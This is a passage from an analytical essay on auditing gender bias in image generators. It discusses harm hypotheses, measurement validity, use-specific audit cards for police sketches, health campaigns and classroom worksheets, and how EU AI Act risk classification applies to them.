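2. Advertising delivery. The platform and its users were real and some of the faces were generated, but the gender effect appeared in ads for a career guide and not in ads for jobs.
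3. Applicants' decisions. Pictures can affect belonging, but the field experiment that counted applications found no effect.
4. Training data. Researchers disagree about the first step, and the later ones are speculative.

Advertising could reasonably come first, because it requires the fewest assumptions about how people behave outside an experiment. For race, it would clearly come first.

There appears to be no documented case of someone losing a job, a home or a loan because of a generated image. The closest complaint about job ads comes from Real Women in Trucking, which accused Meta of discriminating against women and older people. Its evidence included more than 75 job ads that reached mostly men. One of these, for truck drivers in North Carolina, had an audience that was only 5% female. But the complaint was about Meta's system for delivering ads, and the type of job could explain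 much of the skew regardless of the images.

The lack of cases is only weak evidence that such losses don't happen, because they would be hard to notice. A woman can't complain about an ad she never saw, and when Rao and Korolova did their research, Facebook's public ad library didn't report the audience of most job ads. An employer or platform could test for such losses by advertising the same vacancy with different generated pictures, chosen at random, and recording who sees the ad, applies and gets hired.

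## How a harm hypothesis gives a score its meaning

In spring 2024, Sim and colleagues prompted Stable Diffusion XL 100 times for a photo of a software developer's face. Amazon's image-recognition software labelled 92 of the results as men and 2 as women, and gave the other 6 neither label. In the US, 20.3% of software developers are women.

A share of 2% is strong evidence of a skew, but it isn't enough to show that the images harm anyone. To show harm, an auditor also needs a reference, a reason to think the score measures the right concept, and a use in which the skew could leave someone worse off. The gap is 18 percentage points if the reference is the US workforce and 48 if it is an even split. For the images of hospital executives, the choice of reference also changed which generator looked best.

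Luna and colleagues treat harms as hypotheses, so an auditor first writes down who the images might harm and how, then asks whether the score is relevant evidence.

### Does the score measure the right concept?

A score is valid if it measures what people take it to measure. Social scientists have studied this problem for decades, because concepts like intelligence or democracy can't be measured directly with an instrument, as temperature can. *Measurement and Fairness* (Jacobs and Wallach, 2021) applied their methods to algorithms. According to *Measuring What Matters* (Rismani, Shelby and colleagues, 2025), that paper found that common fairness metrics often blur the distinction between a concept and the procedure used to measure it. An image audit does this if it defines gender bias as its mean absolute deviation score.

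Harvey, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding and Meeting Practitioner Needs When Measuring Representational Harms*, describe four steps for avoiding this, drawing on later work by Wallach and co-authors (2025). With software developers as the example, they are:

1. Systematise: turn a broad idea into a specific definition. "Gender bias" might become "women appear less often among pictured software developers than among real ones".
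2. Operationalise: design the procedure, including the prompt, the number of images, the labelling method and the formula.
3. Apply: run the procedure and get a number.
4. Interrogate: check whether the definition, the procedure and the number hold up.

Harvey and colleagues say that designers often jump straight to the second step. Nobody can then judge how well the metric works, because the designers haven't said what it is supposed to measure.

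The rest of the data from Sim and colleagues shows how much the definition matters. Women made up 1–12% of the images for their six stereotypically male occupations and 83–96% for their six stereotypically female ones. Pooling all 1,200 images gives 48% women and 46% men. If "gender bias" means that the generator draws too few women overall, this set shows almost none. If it means that the generator assigns jobs by gender, the set shows an extreme case. (The near-even total comes from the researchers' choice of occupations, so it isn't evidence that the model is balanced in general.)

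For software developers, 2% is a valid measure of under-representation relative to the workforce, at least for this prompt. Together with the figures for the other jobs, it is also good evidence of stereotyping in the images. It doesn't measure whether the images discourage applicants or change beliefs, and a better classifier wouldn't change that.

### The parts of a usable hypothesis

A harm hypothesis should be specific enough that a test could show it is wrong, which requires nine parts. The table lists these parts for an invented software firm and compares them with what Luna and colleagues provide.

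| Part | Example | In Luna and colleagues' framework |
|---|---|---|
| Scenario | A US firm generates ten pictures of "a software developer" and publishes them all on its careers page | Supplied |
| People affected | Women qualified for the job who visit the page | Supplied only in general terms, such as a broad audience |
| Output pattern | None of the ten pictures shows a woman | Supplied |
| Route | The visitors conclude that they wouldn't belong at the firm | Supplied in outline |
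| Outcome | Fewer of them apply | Supplied as a type of harm, usually without a specific event |
| Metric | Women's share of the images, then the share of qualified female visitors who apply | Supplied for images, with one method for testing viewers |
| Reference | A page with five women and five men | Left to the auditor |
| Threshold | A fall of at least one percentage point in applications | Left open |
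| Result that would count against it | A large trial that rules out a fall of that size | Left open |

For each use, Luna and colleagues fill in a card with the parts of a harm hypothesis they supply. They leave the threshold open, which is reasonable because no number would suit every deployment. They also don't say in advance what would count against the hypothesis, which is a bigger problem, because an auditor can then report a skewed image set as support for it and a balanced one as a reason to look for subtler bias.

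The reference is the hardest part to choose. Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, suggest a way to do it that starts with people and not with images. The auditor names the benefit or harm at stake, the features that may justify a difference in who gets it (such as need or merit) and the features that may not (such as gender). A system $h$ is fair if

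$$F^h(b \mid s, d) = F^h(b \mid s', d)$$

where $F^h$ is the distribution of the benefit or harm $b$, $d$ is a level of the justifying features, and $s$ and $s'$ are any two groups that differ only in features that shouldn't matter.

For the careers page, $b$ could be encouragement to apply, $d$ the visitor's qualifications, and $s$ and $s'$ women and men. The page should then encourage equally qualified women and men equally. The pictures don't have to match the workforce or be half female. A page with women in two of its ten pictures could meet this requirement, and a page with women in five might not if all five look like decoration.

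Even with this principle, a second version of the page is still needed for comparison to show how much the pictures contribute, since equally qualified women might apply less often because of the firm's pay or reputation.

### Ten pictures of software developers

If a generator draws women with probability $p$ and the firm publishes $n$ images without choosing among them, the chance that none shows a woman is

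$$P(\text{no woman}) = (1-p)^n$$

For ten images:

| Women's share of the generator's output | Chance that ten images show no woman |
|---|---|
| 2% (Stable Diffusion XL) | 82% |
| 20.3% (US software developers) | 10% |
| 50% | 0.1% |

A firm that used this generator would probably get an all-male page, while a generator that matched the workforce would produce one about once in ten attempts. This seems more useful to report than "18 points below the workforce", because it describes something visitors would see.

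The 82% is imprecise because, with 2 women in 100 images, the true share of women could plausibly be between 0.2% and 7%. That range puts the chance of an all-male page between 48% and 98%. Counting all six unlabelled images as women would put it at 43%. An all-male page would be a serious possibility in any of these cases.

The calculation also assumes that the firm uses the same prompt as the researchers and takes the first ten images. Even if the recruiter wanted to include a woman and generated 40 images, there would be a 45% chance that none of them showed one. Changing the prompt would be much more effective than generating more images.

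The same formula can set a threshold for the generator. Suppose the firm will accept at most a 10% chance of an all-male set. The generator then needs to draw women at least this often:

| Pictures published | Minimum share of women |
|---|---|
| 3 | 54% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 30 | 7% |

A generator that drew women 25% of the time would pass for the ten-picture page and fail for a three-picture leaflet. No single cut-off for the bias score could be right for both. (For the leaflet, it would be easier to ask for a woman in one of the pictures than to find a generator that draws mostly women.)

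This covers only the output pattern. The rest of the hypothesis is that all-male pictures reduce applications from women, and the evidence for that is weak. Pictures can affect whether people feel they belong in a field, but in the one field experiment on applications, the gender of the worker pictured made no difference to how many men applied.

The firm could test the hypothesis by showing each visitor one of two pages at random. If 5% of qualified female visitors normally apply, the firm would need about 6,700 such visitors per page to reliably detect a fall to 4%. Finding no difference in a trial with only 300 per page would be almost no evidence against the hypothesis.

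Few firms have that much traffic. A smaller firm could randomly assign a few hundred qualified women to see one of the two pages and ask how likely they would be to apply. That would test whether the pictures affect women's stated willingness to apply, but it would leave uncertain whether they affect actual applications. Because a mixed set of pictures costs little to publish, I expect most firms to fix the page without running either test. That is sensible, but they shouldn't claim afterwards that they prevented a measured harm.

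### The same score in two other uses

Now suppose a novelist generates one picture of a software developer to help imagine a character. The score is still 2%, and the picture will almost certainly show a man, but there are no applicants, and only the novelist sees it. The picture might make the novelist more likely to write a male character, which readers would eventually notice. But that is a different hypothesis about how harm occurs, and the novelist may well have already decided on the character's gender.

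In the second case, a designer prepares the same ten-picture careers page but asks the generator for five women and five men, then retouches the results. The default share of women does not affect the published page because every prompt specifies gender. An auditor would learn more from checking whether the generator follows requests for women as reliably as requests for men, and whether the finished pictures show both as competent developers.

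The default could still take up some of the designer's time. This could be a quality-of-service harm if women had to correct the generator more often than men to get pictures of people like themselves. For a designer whose job is to plan the page anyway, it seems only a minor inconvenience.

### What about 800 existing measures signal

Stopping at the score is common beyond image audits. Rismani and colleagues collected 791 measures of how well AI systems follow ethical principles from 257 computing papers. They sorted the measures using ideas from safety engineering, where an attribute is an observable property, a criterion is the limit it should stay within, and a hazard is a state in which the attribute has gone outside that limit and could lead to harm. Harm is what people experience. In the recruitment example, women's share of the pictures is the attribute, an all-male page is the hazard,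 and a qualified woman's missed opportunity is the harm.

Most of the measures concern the early part of this chain:

- 57% assess the model and 43% its output, while 25% assess how users interact with the output. (Some measures fall into more than one group.)
- Of the 104 measures linked to representational harm, none assesses users' interaction with the output.
- Only 27% of all the measures come with an explicit criterion, and few of the papers that state one discuss what the threshold should be.
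- Rismani and colleagues found no case in which researchers had traced a measurement of one component, such as a model, to a harm that users later experienced.

The last finding has limits. The review covers computing papers, mostly up to August 2023, so it would have missed many of the experiments on viewers, which are mostly more recent and often run by psychologists. It also covers many kinds of AI, from recommender systems to language models, rather than focusing on image generators. It supports the claim that people who design measures rarely trace them to a harm, but it is weaker evidence about whether anyone else has.

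Borrowing a threshold from another field doesn't solve the problem either. One of the few familiar ones is the rule of thumb that a disadvantaged group's selection rate should be at least 80% of the most advantaged group's. This makes sense for hiring, where a selection rate is the share of a group's applicants who succeed. An image generator has no applicants, so it has no selection rate. An auditor could still divide 2% by 20.3%, get about 0.1 and fail the generator, but the result wouldn't be a ratio of selection rates, which is what the 80% threshold was meant for.

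### What practitioners do with the numbers

Between June and August 2024, Harvey and colleagues interviewed 12 people, mostly at technology companies, who evaluate AI systems for representational harms. One said that after using a measurement tool "you end up with a number" and then have to decide when it becomes a problem. The interviewees worked on language models, so the details may differ for image generators, but the main complaint would apply to both.

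All 12 interviewees had rejected publicly available tools because the tools weren't specific enough to the system or its use. One needed tests for workplace situations, which general chat data didn't cover. Many also doubted that the tools measured the right concept. One interviewee found that many samples in a dataset for detecting gender bias in hate-speech filters merely contained words about gender. *Gaps Between Research and Practice When Measuring Representational Harms* (2024), an earlier paper on what appear to be the same interviews, reports that 11 of the 12 raised validity problems.

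These interviews can't show how common such problems are. Harvey and colleagues cold-emailed 73 practitioners and interviewed one of them, and they think people who had struggled with the tools were probably more likely to take part. Still, the complaints are roughly what one would expect if most measures have no stated use or criterion.

### How people link biases to harms

In *ECHO*, Tantalaki, Vei and Vakali (2025) tried to come up with harm hypotheses by asking people who aren't experts. They wrote 40 short scenarios about biased AI in disease diagnosis and hiring, varying the type of bias and the person affected. After an introductory lecture, 251 students from two European universities each read two scenarios and chose up to two likely harms from a list. ChatGPT-4 answered the same questions for every scenario, and the researchers pooled its answers with the students'.

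Respondents linked the same type of bias to different harms in the two domains. When the training data left out part of the population, 60% of the answers for patients included damage to health or well-being, while the most common choice for job applicants was a lost opportunity, at 58%. This fits the idea that a bias has no fixed harm.

These results are unsurprising, since a scenario about diagnosis tends to make people think about health. The statistics are also weak. Each scenario received only about 16 answers, and the tests compared types of bias within each domain, not one domain with the other. Only one of the eight combinations of domain and affected party showed a significant difference between types of bias at the 5% level. Some participants also chose "technology-facilitated violence" for scenarios that contained no violence.

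ECHO provides evidence about which harms people expect, but Tantalaki and colleagues don't claim it shows that the biases cause those harms. It didn't cover image generators, but an auditor could still use its method to collect candidate hypotheses, preferably from people closer to the situation than students. For the careers page, those people would be female developers who have recently looked for a job.

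### Objections

A company that audits its own product could test only hypotheses about harms it expects not to find. There is some evidence of a milder version of this. Five of the 12 practitioners told Harvey and colleagues that they gave low priority to harms they didn't know how to fix. This is partly understandable because time is limited, but a harm without a known fix can be as serious as any other.

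Auditors have similar freedom with scores, and it is harder to see. A company that wanted a good result from Stable Diffusion XL could report the pooled 48% for the twelve occupations and omit the 2%. With a written hypothesis, readers can at least see which use, reference and threshold the auditor chose, and object to them. This works best if the auditor publishes the hypotheses before generating any images, includes some proposed by outsiders, and releases the image counts so that others can test their own.

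Truong and colleagues also suggest ranking concerns by how often the harm occurs, how severe it is and how it is distributed across groups. A company could still rank them badly, but it would have to give reasons. I don't think any of this fully answers the objection when the company controls access to the product, and independent auditors would help more than a better template.

**Common scores allow comparisons between models.** This seems to me the strongest objection. The developer of a general-purpose generator can't write a hypothesis for every careers page and classroom. If one version draws 2% of software developers as women and the next draws 12%, that change is useful to know about whatever the images are for. Comparisons also help people interpret scores. Harvey and colleagues recommend that designers of metrics publish typical results for known datasets and explain, for example,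 what a score of 0.3 means compared with 0.8.

The best reply is to keep common tests but claim less for them. Developers of image generators could publish the share of women for each prompt in a standard set, with the number of images and the labelling method. A firm could then apply its own harm hypothesis to the figure for software developers. If the share of women rose from 2% to 12%, for example, the chance that a set of ten images would show only men would fall from 82% to 28%. A single overall score wouldn't allow this calculation because it doesn't give the share for each prompt.

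Metrics with the same name may measure different things. Truong and colleagues found no clear way to compare the results of three metrics for stereotyping in text. One counts distinctive words, another compares the sentiment of whole responses, and the third scores words for emotion. Popular tests can also lose their value once developers know them. Half of the interviewed practitioners were uneasy about public benchmarks because a model might have trained on the test data. Similarly, a developer of an image generator could balance "doctor" and "nurse", which appear in many audits, and leave hundreds of other jobs unchanged.

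A harm hypothesis covers only harms that someone has thought of, so unforeseen harms go untested. Some complaints from Stable Diffusion users would have been hard to predict, such as their anger that a filter had hidden pictures of women from their country. Luna and colleagues make this problem somewhat worse by limiting their typology to harms that earlier research has observed. ECHO wouldn't solve it, since participants chose from a fixed list.

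A fixed metric has the same limitation, because a count of women can't detect a harm that doesn't depend on how many women appear. Broad counts can still be useful as a warning, since an unexpected result for one prompt gives the auditor a reason to look at the images and consider how they might affect people. For harms that don't show up in a count, there is probably no substitute for open-ended interviews before release and a way for people to complain afterwards.

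Auditors also need to revisit the question over time. None of the papers that Rismani and colleagues reviewed discussed how its measures could support long-term monitoring. The software firm might test its careers page once, find no effect on applications, and a year later use the same generator for a school outreach campaign. The earlier test would provide very little evidence about how the new pictures affect twelve-year-olds.

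## Auditing one model for policing, public communication and classrooms

Suppose an image generator draws men in 90 of every 100 pictures when the prompt leaves gender open. A police officer could use it to sketch a suspect, a health agency to illustrate a vaccination campaign, and a teacher to make worksheets. The share of men is the same in each case, but the people at risk and the evidence an auditor would need are different.

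Luna and colleagues designed the THUMB card (short for "Text-to-image Harms-informed Use-case-aligned Metrics of gender Bias") as a template for auditing one model across different uses, and published a card each for policing, public communication and classrooms. They assigned each card a risk level from the EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI. The cards are a sensible way to plan an audit, but their risk levels match the Act less closely than they appear to.

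### What goes on a card

A THUMB card has five fields:

- the context in which people use the generator
- a scenario, with typical prompts and the ways gender bias might show up in the images
- example images that illustrate the harm
- the harm hypotheses for that context
- an audit strategy, which names the metrics to use and what to document.

Developers and product teams can use a card before release to choose prompts and tests, then record the results. Compliance staff can use it to judge whether the evidence is strong enough given the risk. Internal and external auditors can use it to check what the team tested and under which assumptions.

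A model card, by contrast, describes a whole model. Each model normally has one model card, but it could have a separate THUMB card for every use. A model card might record that 90% of the people the generator draws are men. The THUMB card for worksheets would also have to include the harm this could cause in a classroom and the tests to check for it.

The three published cards are plans and contain no test results.

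| | Suspect sketches | Media and health images | Educational and creative images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk level | High | Limited | Minimal |
| Harm hypotheses | All five categories | All five, with allocative impact as an indirect effect of wide exposure | All except allocative impact |
| Tests | Gender counts, embedding tests and downstream tasks such as prompt following | Gender counts first, with the other two families added | Gender counts, with the others where relevant |
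| Documentation | Settings, known labelling errors, and checks with different starting noise and wording | Prompts, settings and the limits of the labels | Prompts and settings |

Luna and colleagues use the risk level to decide how strong the evidence should be, but not as a pass mark, so the auditor still has to get pass criteria from elsewhere.

### A default to men in suspect sketches

The example prompt on the police card, "Provide the sketch of a person robbed me", doesn't mention gender, but Luna and colleagues expect the generator to draw a man. They also give examples in which male suspects have more aggressive postures during an arrest, while female suspects wear more revealing clothes and look submissive.

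For the default to men, they suggest measuring either the gap between the genders or the distance from real-world proportions. Neither is a good reference for a sketch, which is supposed to look like one particular person. Suppose that men commit 80% of robberies in a city (an invented figure) and that the witnesses to 100 of them couldn't tell the robber's gender. If the generator has no other clue, its mistakes would be:

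| Men among the sketches | Sketches with the wrong gender | Woman did it, sketch shows a man | Man did it, sketch shows a woman |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50 | 10 | 40 |
| 80% | 32 | 16 | 16 |
| 90% | 26 | 18 | 8 |
| 100% | 20 | 20 | 0 |

The generator that draws men and women equally often would get the best score on most bias metrics and make the most mistakes. One that matches the actual share of male robbers would also make more mistakes than one that always draws a man. But when the generator always draws a man, every mistake points the police towards innocent men and away from a guilty woman. Under-representation of women usually suggests that women lose out, but here the men who resemble the sketch could be worse off.

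None of these settings is acceptable, because even the most accurate one gets a fifth of the sketches wrong. A better design would prompt the officer for the suspect's gender and wouldn't draw a face if the witness didn't know it. An ordinary image generator instead fills in whatever the description leaves out, including the shape of the jaw and the distance between the eyes.

When the witness states a gender, the generator's default gender shouldn't matter, and the auditor can test whether the generator follows descriptions of women as reliably as descriptions of men. Counting the details in each sketch that the witness never mentioned would also help.

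To find out whether generated sketches mislead investigations, an auditor needs to study investigators. One could give detectives the same mock case file, randomly assign each of them a generated sketch, a police artist's sketch or only the written description, and compare whom they shortlist. The police card has no test like this. Of the three cards, only the classroom card lists a test on people, an optional measurement of viewers' implicit bias.

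### Who looks like an authority in a health campaign

In a vaccination campaign, the model's default to men matters mainly because it affects who appears in which role. If the agency asks for "a doctor encouraging vaccination" and publishes ten results, about nine will show a male doctor. A second set of pictures might show mothers bringing their children to the clinic. The campaign could then include as many women as men while nearly all the medical advice seems to come from men.

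An auditor should therefore count women separately among the people giving advice and the people receiving it. An even split is a reasonable target for the doctors, unlike for suspects, because the agency is choosing whom to present as an expert rather than making a claim about a particular person. The same default could cause a different problem among patients. If a campaign about heart attacks showed only men, some women might conclude that the warning wasn't meant for them. The agency could test for this before publishing.

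Explicitly asking for women may not be enough. Luna and colleagues describe prompts for a woman doctor that produce a nurse, while the same prompt for a man produces a doctor. Their summary table pairs this problem with metrics that only label gender, which would miss it because a female nurse has the requested gender. If 95 of 100 images for "a woman doctor" showed a woman but only 70 showed someone who looked like a doctor, gender accuracy would be 95%, but the agency would have to discard at least 30 images. The card also recommends checking how well the whole image matches the prompt, which could catch the mistake.

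Luna and colleagues say that such errors can make a health message less credible, but they cite no experiment showing this. An agency could test it fairly cheaply by showing people the same advice with different pictures and asking how much they trust the advice.

### What children learn from worksheets

The classroom card covers prompts such as "a nurse" and "a doctor", where the images could teach pupils that some jobs are for men and others for women. Evidence for this is thin because the experiments on viewers' beliefs tested adults.

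Teachers can easily correct a single worksheet, because they see the picture before the class does and can ask for another. But a teacher who looks at one worksheet at a time may not notice that almost every scientist, pilot and engineer since September has been a man. The auditor should therefore count the men and women shown in each occupation across a whole term's material. An even split between men and women seems right for lessons about careers, while pictures of historical events should match the historical record.

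To measure what pupils learn, researchers could randomly assign whole classes to worksheets with different pictures. Several weeks later, they could ask the pupils, in what looks like an unrelated activity, who could do each job. The study would need many classes, since pupils in the same class share a teacher and influence each other. A single school would have too few, but a textbook publisher or an education ministry could run it.

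### What the EU AI Act requires

The Act bans some uses of AI and sets strict requirements for high-risk systems and transparency requirements for certain others. Luna and colleagues treat suspect sketches as high risk because the Act names law enforcement in Annex III, its list of high-risk uses.

The list is narrower than that. The full text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Annex III*, includes five uses of AI in law enforcement:

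- assessing a person's risk of becoming a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- evaluating the reliability of evidence
- assessing the risk that a person will offend or reoffend
- profiling people during an investigation or prosecution.

Drawing a suspect isn't one of the listed uses. The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) describe the list as exhaustive and base classification on the provider's intended purpose, so having an officer review every sketch wouldn't take a listed system off the list.

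In the European Commission's examples, software for forensic reconstruction or image enhancement falls outside that use because it doesn't evaluate the reliability of evidence. But the examples of profiling include software that combines witnesses' descriptions with other personal data to single out potential suspects.

A tool that only turns a description into a face is therefore probably not high-risk under Annex III, but a tool that also searches police records for people who match the description probably is. The boundary is uncertain, because a court might decide that a witness's description is personal data and that predicting a face from it is a kind of profiling. An officer could also type the description into an ordinary chatbot, whose provider never intended it for police work.

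The guidelines may change too. The Commission has promised a final version by the end of 2026, according to Secure Privacy's *EU AI Act high risk classification 2026* (2026). The law firm Skadden's *AI Act Update* (2026) says the guidelines aren't strictly binding but will influence regulators.

Classification matters for gender bias because the Act requires only providers of high-risk systems to have practices for detecting, preventing and correcting biases that could lead to unlawful discrimination or damage fundamental rights. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the Act to allow providers and users of other systems to process sensitive personal data, under strict conditions, to look for bias. This permission doesn't oblige them to look. An audit of generated faces would rarely need it, because the faces don't belong to real people.

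The Act does not require the health agency or the school to count the women in their pictures. Luna and colleagues acknowledge this and describe their audits for these uses as good practice. Other laws, such as equality laws, may still apply.

The Act does set transparency rules for generated images. Article 50 requires providers to mark them in a form that software can read, as the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 AI Act* explains. People who publish a deepfake must also disclose that it is artificial, according to the Commission's *Article 50*. Uses that the law authorises for investigating crime are exempt, and evidently artistic or satirical works carry a lighter duty. The Act defines a deepfake as content that resembles existing people, objects, places or events and would falsely appear authentic, so a picture of an invented doctor in an invented clinic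 may not count.

These duties apply equally to public communication and classrooms. The provider must mark the generator's output whether it appears on a poster or a worksheet, and a realistic fake of a living politician needs disclosure in either place. Luna and colleagues' distinction between limited and minimal risk is therefore mostly their own judgement about how much auditing each use deserves.

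Disclosure also does little about gender bias. Labeling a picture of a doctor as AI-generated doesn't change the gender of the doctor shown, and such labels made no significant difference in AlDahoul, Rahwan and Zaki's experiment.

The amendments of July 2026 also changed several dates:

| Date | Rules that apply from then |
|---|---|
| 2 August 2026 | Deepfake disclosure, and marking for generators launched from this date |
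| 2 December 2026 | Marking for older generators, and new bans on certain sexual images |
| 2 December 2027 | Requirements for high-risk systems in Annex III |
| 2 August 2030 | The same requirements for older high-risk systems intended for public authorities |

The deferral for older generators covers only marking. *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence*, a summary by the Slovenian communications regulator AKOS, confirms that the deferral doesn't extend to deepfakes. The delay for public authorities is longer. If a high-risk police tool reaches the market in autumn 2027 and its design doesn't change significantly, its provider could have until August 2030 to comply.

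The new bans cover child sexual abuse material and realistic images of an identifiable person's intimate parts or sexual activity made without that person's consent. They apply to providers who intend their system to make such images, and to providers whose system foreseeably and repeatedly makes them because it lacks adequate safeguards. A user breaks the rule only by trying to make such an image.

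Luna and colleagues left the banned level out of their framework, and their paper appeared two months before these amendments. An auditor using the framework now should add a check for the banned images, since women are the main targets. But the ban on intimate images doesn't cover invented people, so a generator that sexualises every nurse it draws could still pass. The ban also excludes partly nude pictures that don't reveal intimate parts or show sexual activity, probably including many of the bikini pictures people made with Grok.

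### Problems with auditing by risk level

The framework is still untested, so Luna and colleagues propose studies with developers, auditors and policymakers. A useful trial would assign several teams the same generator and the same use, but give only some of them a THUMB card. If the teams with cards chose more relevant tests and agreed more often about the result, that would be good evidence that the cards help. Two careful teams could currently fill in the same card quite differently, because the template doesn't specify the reference or the threshold.

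The framework's evidence that police use image generators is also weak. Luna and colleagues offer Forensic Sketch AIrtist as a real-world example, but their reference list describes it as a 2022 hackathon project. Teams at hackathons build prototypes quickly, often within a few days. The project shows that people have thought of generating suspect sketches and that a prototype is easy to build, but it isn't evidence that any police force has relied on one. The danger is serious enough to plan for, but the card should present police use as a possibility.

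Images also move between contexts. A suspect sketch becomes public communication when the police publish it to ask for the public's help. A teacher might take a picture from a health campaign, or post a worksheet on a site that thousands of other teachers use. Luna and colleagues recommend stricter tests if a system moves into wider or higher-stakes use, but people can reuse a picture without telling the auditor. The machine-readable mark would show later users that the picture is artificial, but not necessarily that the original audit covered only classroom use. If people are likely to reuse a picture, the auditor should test for the most consequential use that seems realistic.

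The largest problem is probably that a legal risk level is a poor guide to how much harm biased images could do. The Act classifies systems by their intended purpose, without considering how many children see the scientists a generator draws by default, or for how many years. A worksheet from a large publisher could reach far more people than a local health poster, yet the card for worksheets calls for the lightest audit.

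That card also leaves out allocative impact, even though pupils' beliefs about who belongs in a job fit the category. If those beliefs later affected which subjects girls chose, the effect on their careers could be substantial. There is no good evidence that generated worksheets have this effect, but the card for health posters includes allocative impact despite little evidence that the posters lead to lost opportunities.

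Risk levels are useful because auditors have limited time and a wrongful arrest is worse than a stereotyped worksheet. It makes sense to demand stronger evidence before police use a generator at all. The legal category can be one reason for a thorough audit, alongside the number of viewers, their age and how easily someone could correct a mistake. But an auditor who relied on the category alone might wrongly audit a sketching tool less thoroughly after learning that it probably isn't high-risk under Annex III.

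### Asking users to find the harms

All three cards start from harms that researchers already know. *WeAudit* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) presents a system for ordinary users to look for other harms. Users can compare the images from two prompts side by side, see what other users have reported, and write structured reports that others can discuss and verify.

The researchers began by watching 11 people aged 18 to 80 search for harmful biases in Stable Diffusion. Ten had never used an image generator. One participant tried "An African man and his car", suspected a bias in the objects the model gives to different people, and tested this small harm hypothesis by comparing the same man in the US and in Africa. Participants also noticed more when they tried prompts about places they had lived or their own jobs and hobbies, but most didn't think of doing this until the researchers suggested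 it.

Deng and colleagues then had 45 people use the finished system for three weeks and interviewed 10 industry practitioners about it. They conclude that the system helped users notice harms that might otherwise be missed and report them in a form developers could act on. The practitioners could imagine adding it to their existing work, which is encouraging but weaker than evidence that a developer fixed something because of it.

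There is other evidence that users catch things experts miss. Deng and colleagues cite a study in which people with disabilities reviewed generated images and pointed out that the pictures mostly showed disabled people in wheelchairs, looking sad and lonely. A count of disabled people in the images wouldn't have revealed this.

User reports are better for suggesting hypotheses than for confirming them. In the early sessions, the researchers first showed participants examples of harmful images and explained the harm, which may have influenced what they looked for. A user may also see a pattern in eight images that disappears in 800. The auditor should generate many more images from the user's prompts and add the harm to the card if the pattern holds.

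It matters which users take part in the audit, since people who enjoy experimenting with image generators may never have been stopped by the police for looking like someone else. For suspect sketches, an auditor should recruit people who have been wrongly suspected, along with witnesses and defence lawyers. Female doctors and patients would be good reviewers for the health campaign. For worksheets, teachers could review a term's pictures together, and pupils could say who they think the people are and what they do.
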